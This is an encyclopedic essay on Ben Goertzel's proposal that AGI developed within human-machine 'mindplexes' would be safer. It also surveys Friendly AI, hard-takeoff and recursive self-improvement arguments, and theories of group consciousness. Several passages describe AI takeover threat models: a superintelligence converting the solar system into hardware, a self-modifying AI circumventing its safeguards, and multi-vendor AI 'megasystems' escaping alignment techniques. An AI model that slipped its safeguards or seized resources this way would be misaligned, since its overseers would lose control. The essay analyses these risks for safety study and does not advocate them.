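# Mindplexes and partly merged human-machine minds as a proposed safe route to AGI

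## Background: Friendly AI, the global brain and the idea of merging

A mindplex is a mind whose parts are themselves minds (people, AI systems or both), joined so closely that the whole has its own awareness and control while each member keeps its own. The word comes from *Mindplexes*, a 2003 essay by the AI developer Ben Goertzel that treats such minds as hypothetical. Since 2004 Goertzel has also claimed a safety benefit for mindplexes, arguing that the first machines with general intelligence are more likely to stay tied to human purposes if they develop inside one than if they develop alone.

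The proposal responds to a worry that a small group of futurists came to share around 2000. It also draws on two ideas from outside that group, the global brain and a psychologist's picture of consciousness as a theater.

### General intelligence, and machines that improve themselves

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to achieve complex goals in many different kinds of environment. This wording follows a definition that Goertzel first gave in 1993, and he stresses that an AGI must handle many goals and many environments. A chess program has one goal in one very simple environment, so it does not qualify, however well it plays. Neither does a program that looks for patterns in sales records, or one that does very well in a toy world built by its makers, unless that world is far richer than any so far. These programs cannot apply what they learn in one setting to another,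 and researchers call them narrow AI. Goertzel thought the physical world was rich enough for an AGI to develop in. He thought the same of the Internet, where an AGI would develop among the many people who constantly add and change content.

The border between narrow and general AI is blurry. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) mentions a workshop where a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests for progress toward general intelligence but reached no definite conclusion.

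Superintelligence is an intelligence far beyond the human level in nearly every field. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, illustrates the gap with a comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The gap between a superintelligence and a clever person would be more like the gap between a human and a mouse than the gap between Einstein and the village idiot, who have similar minds.

The usual account of how a machine might get that far is recursive self-improvement: an AI improves its own design, which makes it better at improving its design, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, gave an early version of the argument in a 1996 essay that Goertzel quotes at length. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of engineering work, and that AIs running on those computers do the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as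 fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) add up to four years, after which the speed would, on paper, be infinite.

Physical limits would stop the process before infinity, but the argument only requires that they stop it well above the human level. A weaker point is the assumption that only thinking time holds engineers back, since they also wait for factories and experiments. Yudkowsky has since disowned parts of the essay. Goertzel and Pitt took the possibility seriously but pointed out that, as of 2012, no one had run such a process. It might hit unforeseen bottlenecks or accelerate in unforeseen ways. Writers in this circle call the expected break the Singularity, a term they took from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who used it for the point beyond which prediction fails.

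### The worry, and the answer called Friendly AI

In 2000 Yudkowsky led the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the danger he saw and the kind of machine that would avoid it. In his default scenario, a single AI designed to improve itself goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within weeks or even hours (a "hard takeoff") and gains something close to absolute physical power, after which there would be no second attempt. He considered this the most likely course of events and also the right one to prepare for, just as an engineer designs a bridge for heavier trucks than anyone expects.

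He feared that an AI would do harm through error rather than rebellion. He argued that selfishness and resentment are products of human evolution and would not appear in a program by themselves. But an AI asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might convert the solar system into computing hardware to work on it, killing everyone without any ill will. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm later argued more generally that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for people to stop, and that the result could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours.

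Self-improvement makes the problem harder because an AI that rewrites itself may also change whatever made it safe, or become intelligent enough to get around it. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI staying unintelligent, believing something false or being restrained by force, though these might work for a while. He proposed instead what he called Friendly AI, which reliably acts for human benefit and continues to do so as it rewrites itself.

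He split the job into three problems. Content is getting the AI to make a certain decision correctly, acquisition is getting it to learn what counts as friendly, and structure is building an AI that wants to learn this. He thought only the structure problem was unique to Friendly AI. With this structure, the AI would look for its programmers' mistakes and correct them. He used Gandhi to explain why such an AI would not edit its goals into something worse. Gandhi could have decided to be evil, but he did not because he cared about people and could see that they would suffer.

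Friendly AI still needs a definition of friendliness. In 2001 Yudkowsky emphasized individual choice, saying that an AI should not cause involuntary pain or death and should try to help people get what they ask for. Later he spoke of "humaneness", roughly what human beings wish they were. Goertzel (2004) raised two objections in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He aimed them at a position he called "Humane AI", which he believed to be similar to Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky had complained that a draft of the essay did not do his theory justice. The first objection was that different ways of combining people's wishes may give different results, in which case somebody must choose a method. The second was that people's wishes about themselves may be bad. Goertzel wrote that most people count belief in God as a good part of human nature, whereas he thought it an error that nobody should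 pass on to an AGI. According to Goertzel's 2015 account, Yudkowsky was increasingly impressed over the years by the difficulty of defining the goal and of keeping a mind true to it as it grows beyond human comprehension.

In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted designers to plan on the assumption that an AI would change its own architecture rapidly and without human input. Goertzel's mindplex proposal instead tries to keep humans contributing throughout.

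### Ben Goertzel

When the Friendly AI project began, Goertzel praised it in the opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI*, signing as chief technology officer of Webmind. He led a research team of 20 to 50 people there from 1997 to 2001. The company applied its software to financial prediction, information retrieval and data mining while aiming at something much more general. Its successor, Novamente, was an attempt to build a whole mind by having some two dozen AI methods work on one shared store of knowledge. By 2003 Novamente consisted of a 2,000-page design document and about 50,000 lines of code, which covered roughly a quarter of the design, and it was being used to analyze genetic and protein data. OpenCog followed, an open-source AGI project that in 2012 was controlling characters in games. Goertzel went on to lead SingularityNET, a decentralized marketplace for AI services, but none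 of these systems became an AGI.

Goertzel writes about safety as someone trying to build AGI, so he is not a disinterested party. The last of the nine measures he and Pitt recommend is to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. Yet they do not believe anyone can guarantee friendliness, because nobody can be certain how minds vastly more capable than ours will behave. They hope only to make a good outcome significantly likelier than a bad one. They also recommend keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow and full of human involvement, and linking the AGI tightly with the global brain. Both measures come close to the idea of a mindplex.

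### The global brain

The global brain is the network of people, computers and stored knowledge, regarded as one self-organizing thinking system. According to the website web3.lu, Peter Russell coined the term in a 1982 book, and the first peer-reviewed article on the subject appeared in 1995. Its best-known theorist is Francis Heylighen. Goertzel's *Francis Heylighen* describes him as a physicist by training who came to think that complex computer networks were as good a way of understanding the universe as physics. He works at the Free University of Brussels, where a donation later paid for a Global Brain Institute.

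PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* quotes Heylighen and Lenartowicz's 2016 definition of the global brain as the self-organizing, adaptive network of all the people on the planet together with the technologies that connect them. They argue that people have become so dependent on one another that they now form a single superorganism, an organism whose components are themselves organisms. "Self-organizing" means that nobody plans the whole, but in an interview that Goertzel conducted for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), Heylighen allowed that far-sighted people can contribute useful parts, such as the Web and Wikipedia. He also expected the network's solutions to become far better than any individual human intelligence could produce. Goertzel then asked him, as many people do when they first hear of the idea, whether being absorbed into such a system would take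 away our freedom.

Writers on the global brain differ on how literally to take the word "brain". Heylighen's research group at CLEA, in *Global brain and the future information society*, presents it as a "guiding metaphor". Goertzel, in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, went much further and wrote of the birth of a new kind of organism, a global Web mind. A network can be very good at solving problems without being aware of anything or wanting anything, so a claim about a joint mind needs more than a well-connected society.

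Goertzel and Pitt report that Heylighen considers the engineering of AGI a sideshow at best, because he thinks the network matters more. Goertzel and Pitt disagree. They expect that self-improving AGI, unless somebody restricts it, will eventually far surpass any system in which humans are a significant component, which creates a difficulty for the safety claim. They hope the global brain will help in the early stages, when close contact with a wide range of people might change the course of an AGI's development.

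Goertzel once wrote that the Web's growing intelligence would draw people in, one way or another. Organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Ben Goertzel’s* lists the ways as copying minds into computers, virtual reality, or constant use of clever software. Partial merging, which a mindplex requires, joins a person's thinking to a machine's while the person remains a distinct mind, whereas copying a mind leaves no separate person joined to the machine. Elsewhere on organism.earth, he suggests that a "machine takeover" looks quite different if people are becoming the machines, slowly enough that it feels like a new way of being human.

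### The theater of consciousness

To call a group of minds a mind, one needs some idea of what it would mean for the group to attend to something. Goertzel took his from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compared consciousness to a theater. At any moment a few contents are in focus, like actors under a spotlight, and the rest of the mind can see and respond to them, like an audience in the dark.

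When you drive home on a familiar road while talking to a passenger, you steer and change gear without thinking, because your attention is on the conversation. If a ball bounces out from between two parked cars, it takes all your attention within a second. You stop mid-sentence and brake. You remember that children run after balls, you look for a child, and that evening you can describe the whole event. Vision, memory, movement and speech, which were working separately a moment earlier, are now all dealing with the ball.

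Goertzel planned a software counterpart of the theater for Novamente, a "moving bubble of attention". It consists of the items in the system's memory that are using most of its computing resources at a given time, and any of the system's reasoning methods can work on them freely. This describes the theater's function. Goertzel's essay leaves aside whether a machine or a group with such a theater has subjective experience. He requires a mindplex to have a theater for the whole in addition to those of its members.

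### The question

Yudkowsky would do nearly all the safety work before the takeoff, by building one machine whose goal of being friendly will survive every change it later makes to itself. Goertzel doubts that anyone can be sure they have built such a machine. He would rather keep people inside the process as the machine grows.

Yudkowsky considered whether a community of AIs or humans is more trustworthy than an individual. He answered that it is for humans, because people deceive themselves more easily than they deceive their neighbors. He thought a well-made AI would have no such weakness for others to correct, and that whatever cannot be done with one AI cannot be done with two. This argument assumes that the AI is well made, which Goertzel thinks nobody can guarantee. If Goertzel is right, it remains an open question whether an AGI that grows up as part of a joint human-machine mind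 would be safer than one built to stand alone.

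## What a mindplex is and what it is not

### The definition of 2003

Goertzel took the name "mindplex" from a suggestion by Yudkowsky and defined the term only loosely. In his definition, a mindplex is made up of intelligent systems that each have their own theater of consciousness and control system. These systems interact tightly, frequently exchanging large amounts of information. The mindplex as a whole must also have a powerful control system and an active theater of consciousness.

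A control system is, roughly, whatever picks goals and turns them into action. A member of a mindplex still has its own if it can decide what to do next even when the other members want something different. The mindplex as a whole has one if it can choose a course of action and carry it out as a unit, which takes more than several members happening to do the same thing.

A group's focus of attention is harder to picture than an individual's. A mindplex would need a single focus for the entire group, and the members' minds would contribute to it as sight and memory do when a driver brakes for a ball in the road. Each member would also have a private focus at the same time, so one could work on whatever occupied the group while another thought about something unrelated.

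Goertzel did not quantify how closely the members of a mindplex must be coupled, meaning how much information they exchange, how often, and how directly. Two people who talk all day are closely coupled by human standards, but the two halves of one brain exchange far more information, and do so without words. A mindplex would presumably lie somewhere in between.

A mindplex's members may be people, AI systems or a mixture, and may themselves be mindplexes. Goertzel thought a family of closely linked AI systems would probably form one mindplex and then take part in a larger one spanning the global communication network. His conditions leave open whether a group and its members could both have experiences.

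### Why neither level may dominate

When Goertzel explained the idea, some people replied that mindplexes already exist, giving the human mind or human social groups as examples. Both answers have some merit. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a society of many simple agents. Some psychologists think that a person contains several subpersonalities, such as one who is strict at work and one who sulks in front of their parents. Goertzel grants that social groups have some control over themselves and some group-level awareness.

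He nevertheless excludes both human minds and social groups. In a healthy human mind the whole is in charge, and the agents or subpersonalities exist to serve it. In a social group the individuals are in charge. The group thinks much more crudely than its members do, and its intelligence works mostly by influencing their minds. A mindplex is a hypothetical system "in which neither level is dominant, and both levels are extremely powerful." It would be like a person whose subpersonalities were all complete human beings with independent thoughts, but who still functioned as one effective person. It would also resemble a society cohesive enough to have the awareness and self-control we expect of an individual.

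Power matters as much as balance in a mindplex. A committee of tired people who cannot agree on anything is balanced in a way, since neither the committee nor its members get much done, but it is not a mindplex. The word "healthy" matters too. A person with a severely divided personality might have several strong subpersonalities, but they would not add up to an effective whole.

Goertzel still held two decades later that groups think crudely. He guesses that the mind of a present-day society is less focused than a person's, and compares it, very roughly, to a child who has not yet reached the stage of concrete logic and has grown up without language or books. He says societies do not talk to one another in language and do not appear to reason deliberately. Individual people write the treaties that governments sign and make the speeches in parliamentary debates, so even these apparent counterexamples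 fit his claim that a group thinks mostly through its members.

A deeper objection is that the difference between a mind and a society depends on how we look at it. *Cognitive Development of the Web* (2015) contrasts Minsky's "society of mind", where we start from an individual and find the many parts that produce it, with a "mind of society", where we start from a group and notice that it acts like an agent. Both views concern the same boundary between individual and collective, and the agent is already a collective. The sociologist Tom Burns, whom the paper quotes, counts families, communities, administrative organizations and states as social agents. On this account, it would be arbitrary to call a person a mind and a state only a group.

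Goertzel can agree that people and states are both collectives and both agents, and still ask how much of the thinking happens at each level. The answer depends on the system and does not change with the point of view. But the distinction then rests entirely on the word "dominant", which he leaves undefined.

He seems to use dominance in two senses. When he says that a group thinks more crudely than its members, he is comparing how well the levels think. When he says that subpersonalities exist in the service of the whole person, he is asking which level serves the other. The two senses can give different answers, since a bureaucracy may be far less intelligent than any of its clerks and still control them all. A usable test would have to cover both, perhaps by looking at what happens when the whole and a member have conflicting goals. If the same level prevails every time, that level dominates,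 even if the other is more intelligent.

Goertzel's best example has this problem. He imagined a community of AI systems that communicate through a shared vocabulary (a scheme he called Psynese), kept on servers that have full minds and goals of their own. A server's mind would be roughly a weighted average of the minds it serves, and it would influence them by shaping the language they think in. Goertzel concluded that this clearly fulfils the definition of a mindplex. It does meet the two numbered conditions, since both levels have theaters and control systems and the members exchange a great deal. It is unclear, though, whether neither level would dominate. He wrote that the members would be independent minds whose thoughts the servers continually nudge, and he had very little faith in his ability to predict how the whole would behave. Without such a prediction, nobody can say whether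 the nudging would stay mild enough to keep the servers from dominating the members.

### How the definition changed

Other people soon used the word more loosely. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Yampolskiy collected several classifications of possible minds, including one that Goertzel published in 2006. He summarized a mindplex as a set of collaborating units, each of which is itself a mind. This definition doesn't require the whole to have a mind, so two people writing a book together would qualify. Goertzel had also loosened his own definition by 2006. He treated mindhood as a matter of degree and allowed that human society might already be a mindplex, though to a much smaller extent than a society with a massive AI taking part in its conversations.

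Montes and Goertzel (2020) still required a mindplex to have two levels. In *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*, they describe it as individual constituents, human or AI, together with an encompassing global brain, and hold that both levels have cohesive theaters of consciousness at the same time. Montes, a neuroscientist, and Goertzel returned to the term while writing about unusual states of consciousness, including states in which several people feel that they have fused into one.

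Three years later Goertzel gave a simpler account in an essay for the launch of Mindplex (2023), an online magazine that he and his colleagues were spinning off from SingularityNET. He recalls introducing the word for a mind more unified than human society and less unified than an individual human mind. This account uses a single scale of unity, whereas the 2003 definition depends on how strong each of two levels is. A group can be halfway along the scale without being strong at either level. Suppose the followers of a guru have given up most of their independent judgment, but the sect is too chaotic to act together effectively. It is more unified than society at large and less unified than a person, so it fits the later account, but it fails the 2003 definition at both levels.

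The essay also applies the word to things that already exist. Goertzel calls the magazine itself another form of mindplex, or at least says his team was aiming to create one, meaning a self-organizing body of content and understanding with a vision beyond that of any one contributor. He concedes that any subculture does this in a way, but relies on new technology to make communication more intense and the group's own character more pronounced. He describes the narrow-minded tribes of social media as "proto-mindplexes". He also refers to "mindplexes or other social groups", as though a mindplex were a kind of social group, which he had denied in 2003. An essay launching a magazine may not be the place to look for a careful definition, but a reader who meets the word there will come away with a much weaker idea than the original one.

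The book Goertzel and Montes (2024), in *The Consciousness Explosion*, wrote for a general audience takes a different direction again. A mindplex is now a collection of individual minds that can connect with each other much more closely than human beings can. Each has its own model of itself, its own goals and its own knowledge. Goertzel gives examples of what such minds might do:

- put thoughts directly into each other's minds
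- hand over clones of themselves for the others to consult and study
- adopt each other's goals for a while
- fuse into a combined group mind and separate again, changed by the experience

This description covers the members at least as well as the 2003 definition did, but it leaves the mind of the whole uncertain. Group minds appear only at the end of the list, as something the members could enter and leave, so a collection of minds that exchanged thoughts all day and never fused would still be a mindplex. It is also unclear what happens to the members during a fusion. If they disappear into the group mind and come back later, they and the group mind never exist at the same time, whereas the 2003 definition requires the members and the whole to have their awareness and control simultaneously.

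The new examples also suit AI systems better than people. A program can copy itself, save its state for other programs to study, or move from one robot to another, and Goertzel stresses that human consciousness is tied to one body in a way that an AI's need not be. People cannot copy their minds, and they could join in only with technology that does not exist.

These changes matter for the safety claim. If a mindplex has a mind of its own, one can ask what that mind wants and whether its human members can change it. If it is a loose collection of minds that sometimes merge, the human members may have nothing to influence except each other. The 2003 definition is the most demanding of the four and the only one that comes with a reason for excluding ordinary groups.

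### Six hard cases

The conditions become clearer when one applies them to particular groups, some real and some imaginary.

A company meets the condition on awareness and control among its members, because its employees are complete minds. It also has a fairly good control system of its own. With its budgets, procedures and board, it can pursue a plan that most of its staff dislike, and continue after they have all retired. There is also evidence that a group's performance depends on how its members work together. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (2017) mentions research in which a group's collective intelligence correlated with its members' social sensitivity, cooperation and diversity.

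A company's weak point as a mindplex is its theater of consciousness. It comes closest to having a single focus of attention in an emergency. If a food maker finds glass in its jars, the factory, the lawyers and the press office all turn to the problem, much as the driver's faculties all deal with the ball. But they do so through phone calls and meetings, over hours, and most of the attention occurs inside individual heads. Employees exchange far too little information, far too slowly, to meet the condition of tight interaction. The result on dominance is split. The members think better than the company does, but it has more power over them than they have over it, since it can dismiss them. This is not balance in Goertzel's sense, because the company's own thinking is not powerful.

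Wikipedia's editors are even more loosely connected. Most never exchange a word, and they coordinate largely by changing articles and responding to each other's changes. The community has some control over itself through its policies, its administrators and its habit of settling disputes by discussion, and this works well enough to produce an encyclopedia that no member could have written alone. But it has hardly any common focus. An earthquake may draw hundreds of editors to one article while others continue working on unrelated subjects. The members dominate, so by the standard of 2003 this is a social group with an impressive product, but by the standard of the *Mindplex* essay it has a good claim to be a mindplex, probably a better claim than the magazine has.

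An ant colony is weak at the other level, that of the individual member. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, quotes the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, who explain that no worker's brain contains a plan of the social order and that the colony has no overseer. Colony life arises from the separate programmed responses of the ants. Together these responses form a working control system that lets the colony feed itself, defend itself and move nests, though no part of the colony is in control. An ant's mind falls well short of the independent thought that Goertzel requires of a member, and the colony as a whole has no obvious theater either.

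An ant colony is closer to what *The Morphospace of Consciousness* calls group consciousness than to a mindplex. The paper models group consciousness on the body, in which the organism is conscious and the individual cells are not, so it treats the group as one entity. A mindplex differs in that its members are minds. Goertzel made the same point about the global brain. He wrote that few people want to be neurons in it, but that people are too complex and flexible to do a neuron's job anyway.

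The Borg, a race of cyborgs in *Star Trek*, are the example most people think of, and Goertzel has used them as a contrast at least twice. They capture people, fit them with implants and join them to a collective that thinks and acts as one. The members are very tightly coupled, and the whole has plenty of awareness and control. The members were once full persons, and a few who are cut off from the collective become persons again, so they still have the capacity for independent thought but cannot use it while connected. The Borg therefore fail the condition on members' control and the test of dominance.

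The technology writer Kevin Kelly distinguishes three kinds of collective mind in a list of possible minds that Yampolskiy reproduces. All three are large "supercritical" minds, which seems to mean minds above some threshold of mental power. A global mind is made of brains below the threshold, roughly like an ant colony. A Borg is made of minds above the threshold that are not self-aware. A hive mind is made of minds that are each above the threshold, which is close to a mindplex. Kelly's use of "hive mind" is unusual, because in science fiction the members of a hive mind normally have no will of their own, like the Borg. A mindplex is not a hive mind in that ordinary sense.

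In the *Mindplex* essay, Goertzel imagines a group of best friends in 2050 who share every thought and feeling wirelessly through brain chips. He calls them almost, though not quite, a group mind, more loosely organized than the Borg and "without the fascist flavor". Although the friends are extremely tightly coupled, each still has a will.

If every thought of every friend arrives in every head, it is hard to see how anyone keeps a private theater, and the friends might need some way of shutting each other out to remain several people. The group might also be too loosely joined, because sharing thoughts does not produce decisions. Five friends who know exactly what the others feel about dinner may still want five different dinners. Goertzel describes nothing in the group that would choose for all of them, so it may have strong members and perfect communication but lack a strong whole. The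 group would fit the 2024 definition comfortably, but it would meet the original one only if the sharing led to a common focus and a common will, which the chips make possible but do not guarantee.

The last case is closest to current practice. Suppose a firm's two hundred employees share a work platform with five thousand AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The agents write software, answer customers and pass work to each other, and a coordinating program assigns their tasks.

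The employees qualify as members, but it is doubtful that the agents do. Each agent holds the material for its current task in a working memory and can apply all its abilities to it, which is something like the moving focus of attention that Goertzel planned for Novamente. But an agent's goals come from the firm, and many agents stop running once their task is done. The agents can also exchange thousands of messages while an employee reads one, so the coupling is lopsided. For the firm as a whole, the coordinating program is a real control system. If it also kept a short list of the firm's most pressing problems, which every agent could read and work on at once, the firm would have a better theater than any company made up of people alone.

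A collective level can appear without anyone planning it. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain network. She also warns that AI services from different companies may organize themselves into opaque "megasystems", whose behavior emerges from the interaction of the parts and escapes the usual techniques for keeping an AI aligned. A firm that buys its agents from several suppliers could become part of such a system. The system would be powerful, but it might have no theater of consciousness, and perhaps no one would know it existed.

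Which level dominates in this firm depends on details that an organization chart would not show, such as whether managers set the goals or merely approve what the platform proposes. Goertzel's definition also has a gap, because it compares the members as a body with the whole and does not distinguish between kinds of member. If the five thousand agents balanced the coordinating program, the firm would pass the test of dominance even if the two hundred employees had very little influence.

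The ratings below are judgments, since Goertzel gave no scale for either level. The healthy human mind and his own community of AI systems are included for comparison.

| Case | Members' own awareness and control | Coupling | Awareness and control of the whole | Level that dominates | Mindplex as defined in 2003? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy human mind | Weak | Very tight | Very strong | Whole | No |
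| Company | Very strong | Loose | Control fairly strong, awareness weak | Members in thinking, whole in power | No |
| Wikipedia's editors | Very strong | Very loose | Weak | Members | No |
| Ant colony | Weak | Moderate | Control moderate, no obvious awareness | Whole | No |
| The Borg | Suppressed | Very tight | Very strong | Whole | No |
| Friends with brain chips | Strong, if they can shut each other out | Very tight | Unclear | Probably members | Not quite |
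| Firm with AI agents | Very strong in staff, partial in agents | Tight among agents, loose with staff | Control strong, awareness possible | Depends on who sets the goals | Not yet |
| AI systems sharing a server with a mind | Strong by design | Very tight | Strong by design | Unknown | Yes according to Goertzel, unproven on dominance |

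## Whether a group and its members can both be minds at once

Most real groups fall short of a mindplex because one of the two levels, the group or its members, is weak. Some theories of consciousness imply that no group could have both levels in full, because one conscious mind cannot contain others. Whether that rules out a mindplex depends on what a mind must have, which could be goals and the means to pursue them, a focus of attention, or experience, meaning that it feels like something to be that mind. Goertzel's definition requires only the first two, so a group might satisfy it without having experience.

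### Goals and judgments without experience

In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), the philosopher Christian List builds on a theory of group agency that he developed with Philip Pettit. They define an agent as something that represents how the world is and how it should be, and can act on both. Shoppers who happen to be in the same supermarket are not an agent. Neither are two people carrying a piano downstairs, since their own intentions explain everything they do. According to List, firms, courts and states qualify because social scientists explain what these bodies do by treating them as agents. One could object that a useful description does not prove that a further thing exists. List replies that we should accept what our best theories refer to unless we find a reason not to.

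A court shows how a group can hold a judgment of its own. Suppose a man owes damages if and only if he had a valid contract and did something it prohibited. One judge thinks both are true. Another thinks the contract was valid but he didn't break it, and a third thinks he did the prohibited thing but the contract was void. If the judges vote on each question separately, both questions get a two-to-one yes vote, so the court must conclude that he owes damages, even though two of its three judges believe he does not.

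List goes further and says groups can be aware, in the sense of having information that they can report and act on. The FBI can be aware of one lead in an investigation and miss another. His university, when closed for vacation, responds only to an emergency, such as a scandal in the press, much as a sleeping animal wakes when threatened. He means that groups are literally aware, because awareness in this sense depends only on how a system functions.

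On this reading, a mindplex is not contradictory, because employees and their company are already agents at the same time, and the company has some awareness too. Whether a group's awareness could ever be as focused and powerful as Goertzel requires is an engineering question. The deeper dispute is over whether groups have experiences, and List thinks they probably don't.

### The case for a conscious United States

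In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that materialists have no good reason to be so sure that a group of conscious people isn't itself conscious. Materialists think people are conscious because of how their matter is organized. Most also believe that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens could be, even with very different bodies.

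Schwitzgebel asks readers to imagine squid-like aliens whose brains are spread over a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light. These creatures talk, make art and write philosophy, so gaps between the parts of a brain do not seem to prevent consciousness. He then imagines visitors that look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. The visitors love Shakespeare, though no single insect has any idea of him. Anyone who thinks the visitors are conscious has accepted that a conscious being can be made of smaller animals.

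The last step compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light receptors. If one three-hundredth of what those receptors pick up counts as information from other people, the total is again 10¹⁴. This count is generous, since seeing a street someone else built is a weak form of communication. Schwitzgebel also points out that the country pursues goals, monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau, and negotiates with other countries. He thinks it does all this at least as cleverly as a rabbit.

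Other philosophers have looked for something that consciousness requires and the country lacks. Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness needs very fast, synchronized signaling, but Schwitzgebel replies that this would also exclude intelligent aliens who thought slowly. Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations borrow their meaning from the conscious states of others, as a thermometer's do. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the country, whereas the people who read a thermometer are not parts of the thermometer.

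David Chalmers made a suggestion, without endorsing it, that matters more for mindplexes. Perhaps the country is not conscious because its abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. An imaginary mammoth steered by two little people who sit in its hump and talk would likewise owe its intelligence mostly to them. Schwitzgebel answers that much of the work in a human brain also happens inside subsystems, which then share their results. If Chalmers is right, a mindplex would have particular difficulty being conscious, because its members must be powerful thinkers and a large part of its thinking would have to take place between them.

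In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer holds, roughly, that a whole has no experience if it can function only because some of its parts consciously think about the whole. A country needs officials who know what the country is, whereas the insects in a mammoth need no idea of the mammoth. On this principle, a mindplex would probably have no experience either, because its members would know what they belonged to. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016) that the principle seems ad hoc and may not even exclude all existing groups. He also found it odd that a group's consciousness should depend on details inside its members' heads.

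None of this is evidence that any group is conscious. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has offered a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to explain why it is not, or a reason to distrust grand theories of mind.

### The exclusion rule

List's doubts about group experience rest on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. The theory equates the amount of consciousness in a system with its integrated information, written Φ (phi), which measures how much the system does as a whole that its parts would not do separately.

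List uses a simplified version of Φ from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He divides a system's components into two sets, A and B, holds the current state of A fixed, sets B at random, and measures in bits how uncertain the next state of A becomes. He then does the same with A and B swapped and adds the two results. Φ is the total for whichever division has the smallest total after adjusting for the size of the smaller set.

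Four switches in a ring, each copying the neighbor on its left at every step, have a Φ of 2. If we divide the ring into two pairs of neighbors, one switch in each pair copies a switch in the other pair, whose state is treated as random, so its own next state is random too. The division therefore loses one bit of information in each direction, and no other division loses less for its size. A ring of a million switches also has a Φ of 2, because cutting a ring in half breaks only two connections, however long the ring is. Four switches that only flip their own states have a Φ of 0.

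The theory's prohibition on nested minds comes from a separate postulate, exclusion. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) holds that consciousness must belong to a definite set of units, and that when candidate sets overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. The formal definition in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) requires a conscious system to have a higher Φ than any system that shares elements with it. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply the rule to two people in conversation. The pair has some integrated information, since each person affects the other, but far less than either brain has, so there are two experiences and no third one belonging to the pair.

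Suppose that three friends link their brains with chips like those in Goertzel's story about 2050, and that any two of them together have a lower Φ than one alone. The values below are invented, because nobody can calculate Φ for a brain.

| Strength of the link | Φ of each friend | Φ of the three together | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10, 10, 10 | 4 | Each friend, but not the group |
| Strong | 10, 10, 10 | 12 | The group, but none of the friends |
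| Strong, with one friend who scores higher | 10, 10, 14 | 12 | Each friend, but not the group |

In the last row, the friend at 14 has a higher value than the group. The theory picks conscious systems one at a time, starting with the highest value, so the other two friends are then compared only with what is left, and each keeps their own experience. No set of values makes the group and its members conscious at the same time. Even if the group and each friend scored exactly 10, none would have a higher value than every system it overlaps, so none would meet the 2026 definition.

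The switch from friends to group would also be sudden. At 9.9 there would be three conscious people, and at 10.1 there would be one conscious group and three bodies that might go on talking exactly as before. Tononi and Koch predict the same kind of jump in the opposite direction. If someone gradually reduced the traffic through the 200 million fibers connecting the two halves of a brain, at some point one experience would suddenly become two.

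Schwitzgebel finds Tononi's rule hard to believe. He imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the country integrates more information than any voter's brain. Under the rule, all the voters would then lose consciousness, perhaps because of a single mail-in ballot, and nobody would notice. He also asks why, if a photodiode has a trace of experience under the theory, a pair of people talking should have none.

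Tononi and Koch defend exclusion partly as a way to avoid counting causes twice. They argue that if a neuron's effects already belong to one conscious system, the same effects cannot also help make up another. They also appeal to the fact that each of us has one experience at a time. But a person could not tell by introspection whether something larger that they were part of also had an experience. The evidence for the theory mostly comes from other findings, such as that the cortex responds to a magnetic pulse in a less integrated way under anesthesia. Such evidence supports the link between integration and consciousness inside one brain but does little to show whether one mind can contain another.

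Some researchers would therefore change the rule. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017), which applies the measure to groups of people and of computers, suggests a version of the theory that weakens or drops exclusion. In *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, Hedda Hassel Mørch also considers modifying it, because of questions about how small minds might combine into larger ones.

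Without exclusion, a group would still need a high Φ. List gives three reasons to think that present-day organizations have a very low one:

- They consist of departments that mostly run themselves.
- Even a board of directors would keep working fairly well if some of its members behaved at random.
- Most of the thinking goes on inside individuals.

He allows that a science-fiction group might do better, and a mindplex is roughly such a group. The more tightly it is coupled, the less his points about departments and boards apply. *What it might be like to be a group agent*, a reply to List, likewise argues that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though their consciousness would probably be very different from their members'.

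Goertzel's own design may avoid the exclusion rule, which applies only to systems that overlap. In his community of AI systems, the collective theater is in a server with a mind of its own. The server and members could then all be conscious, but the server would be one more mind alongside the others instead of a mind made out of them. Tononi and Koch would expect little experience in any of them, since they suspect that a digital computer breaks up into many tiny systems with very low Φ.

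### Several workspaces at once

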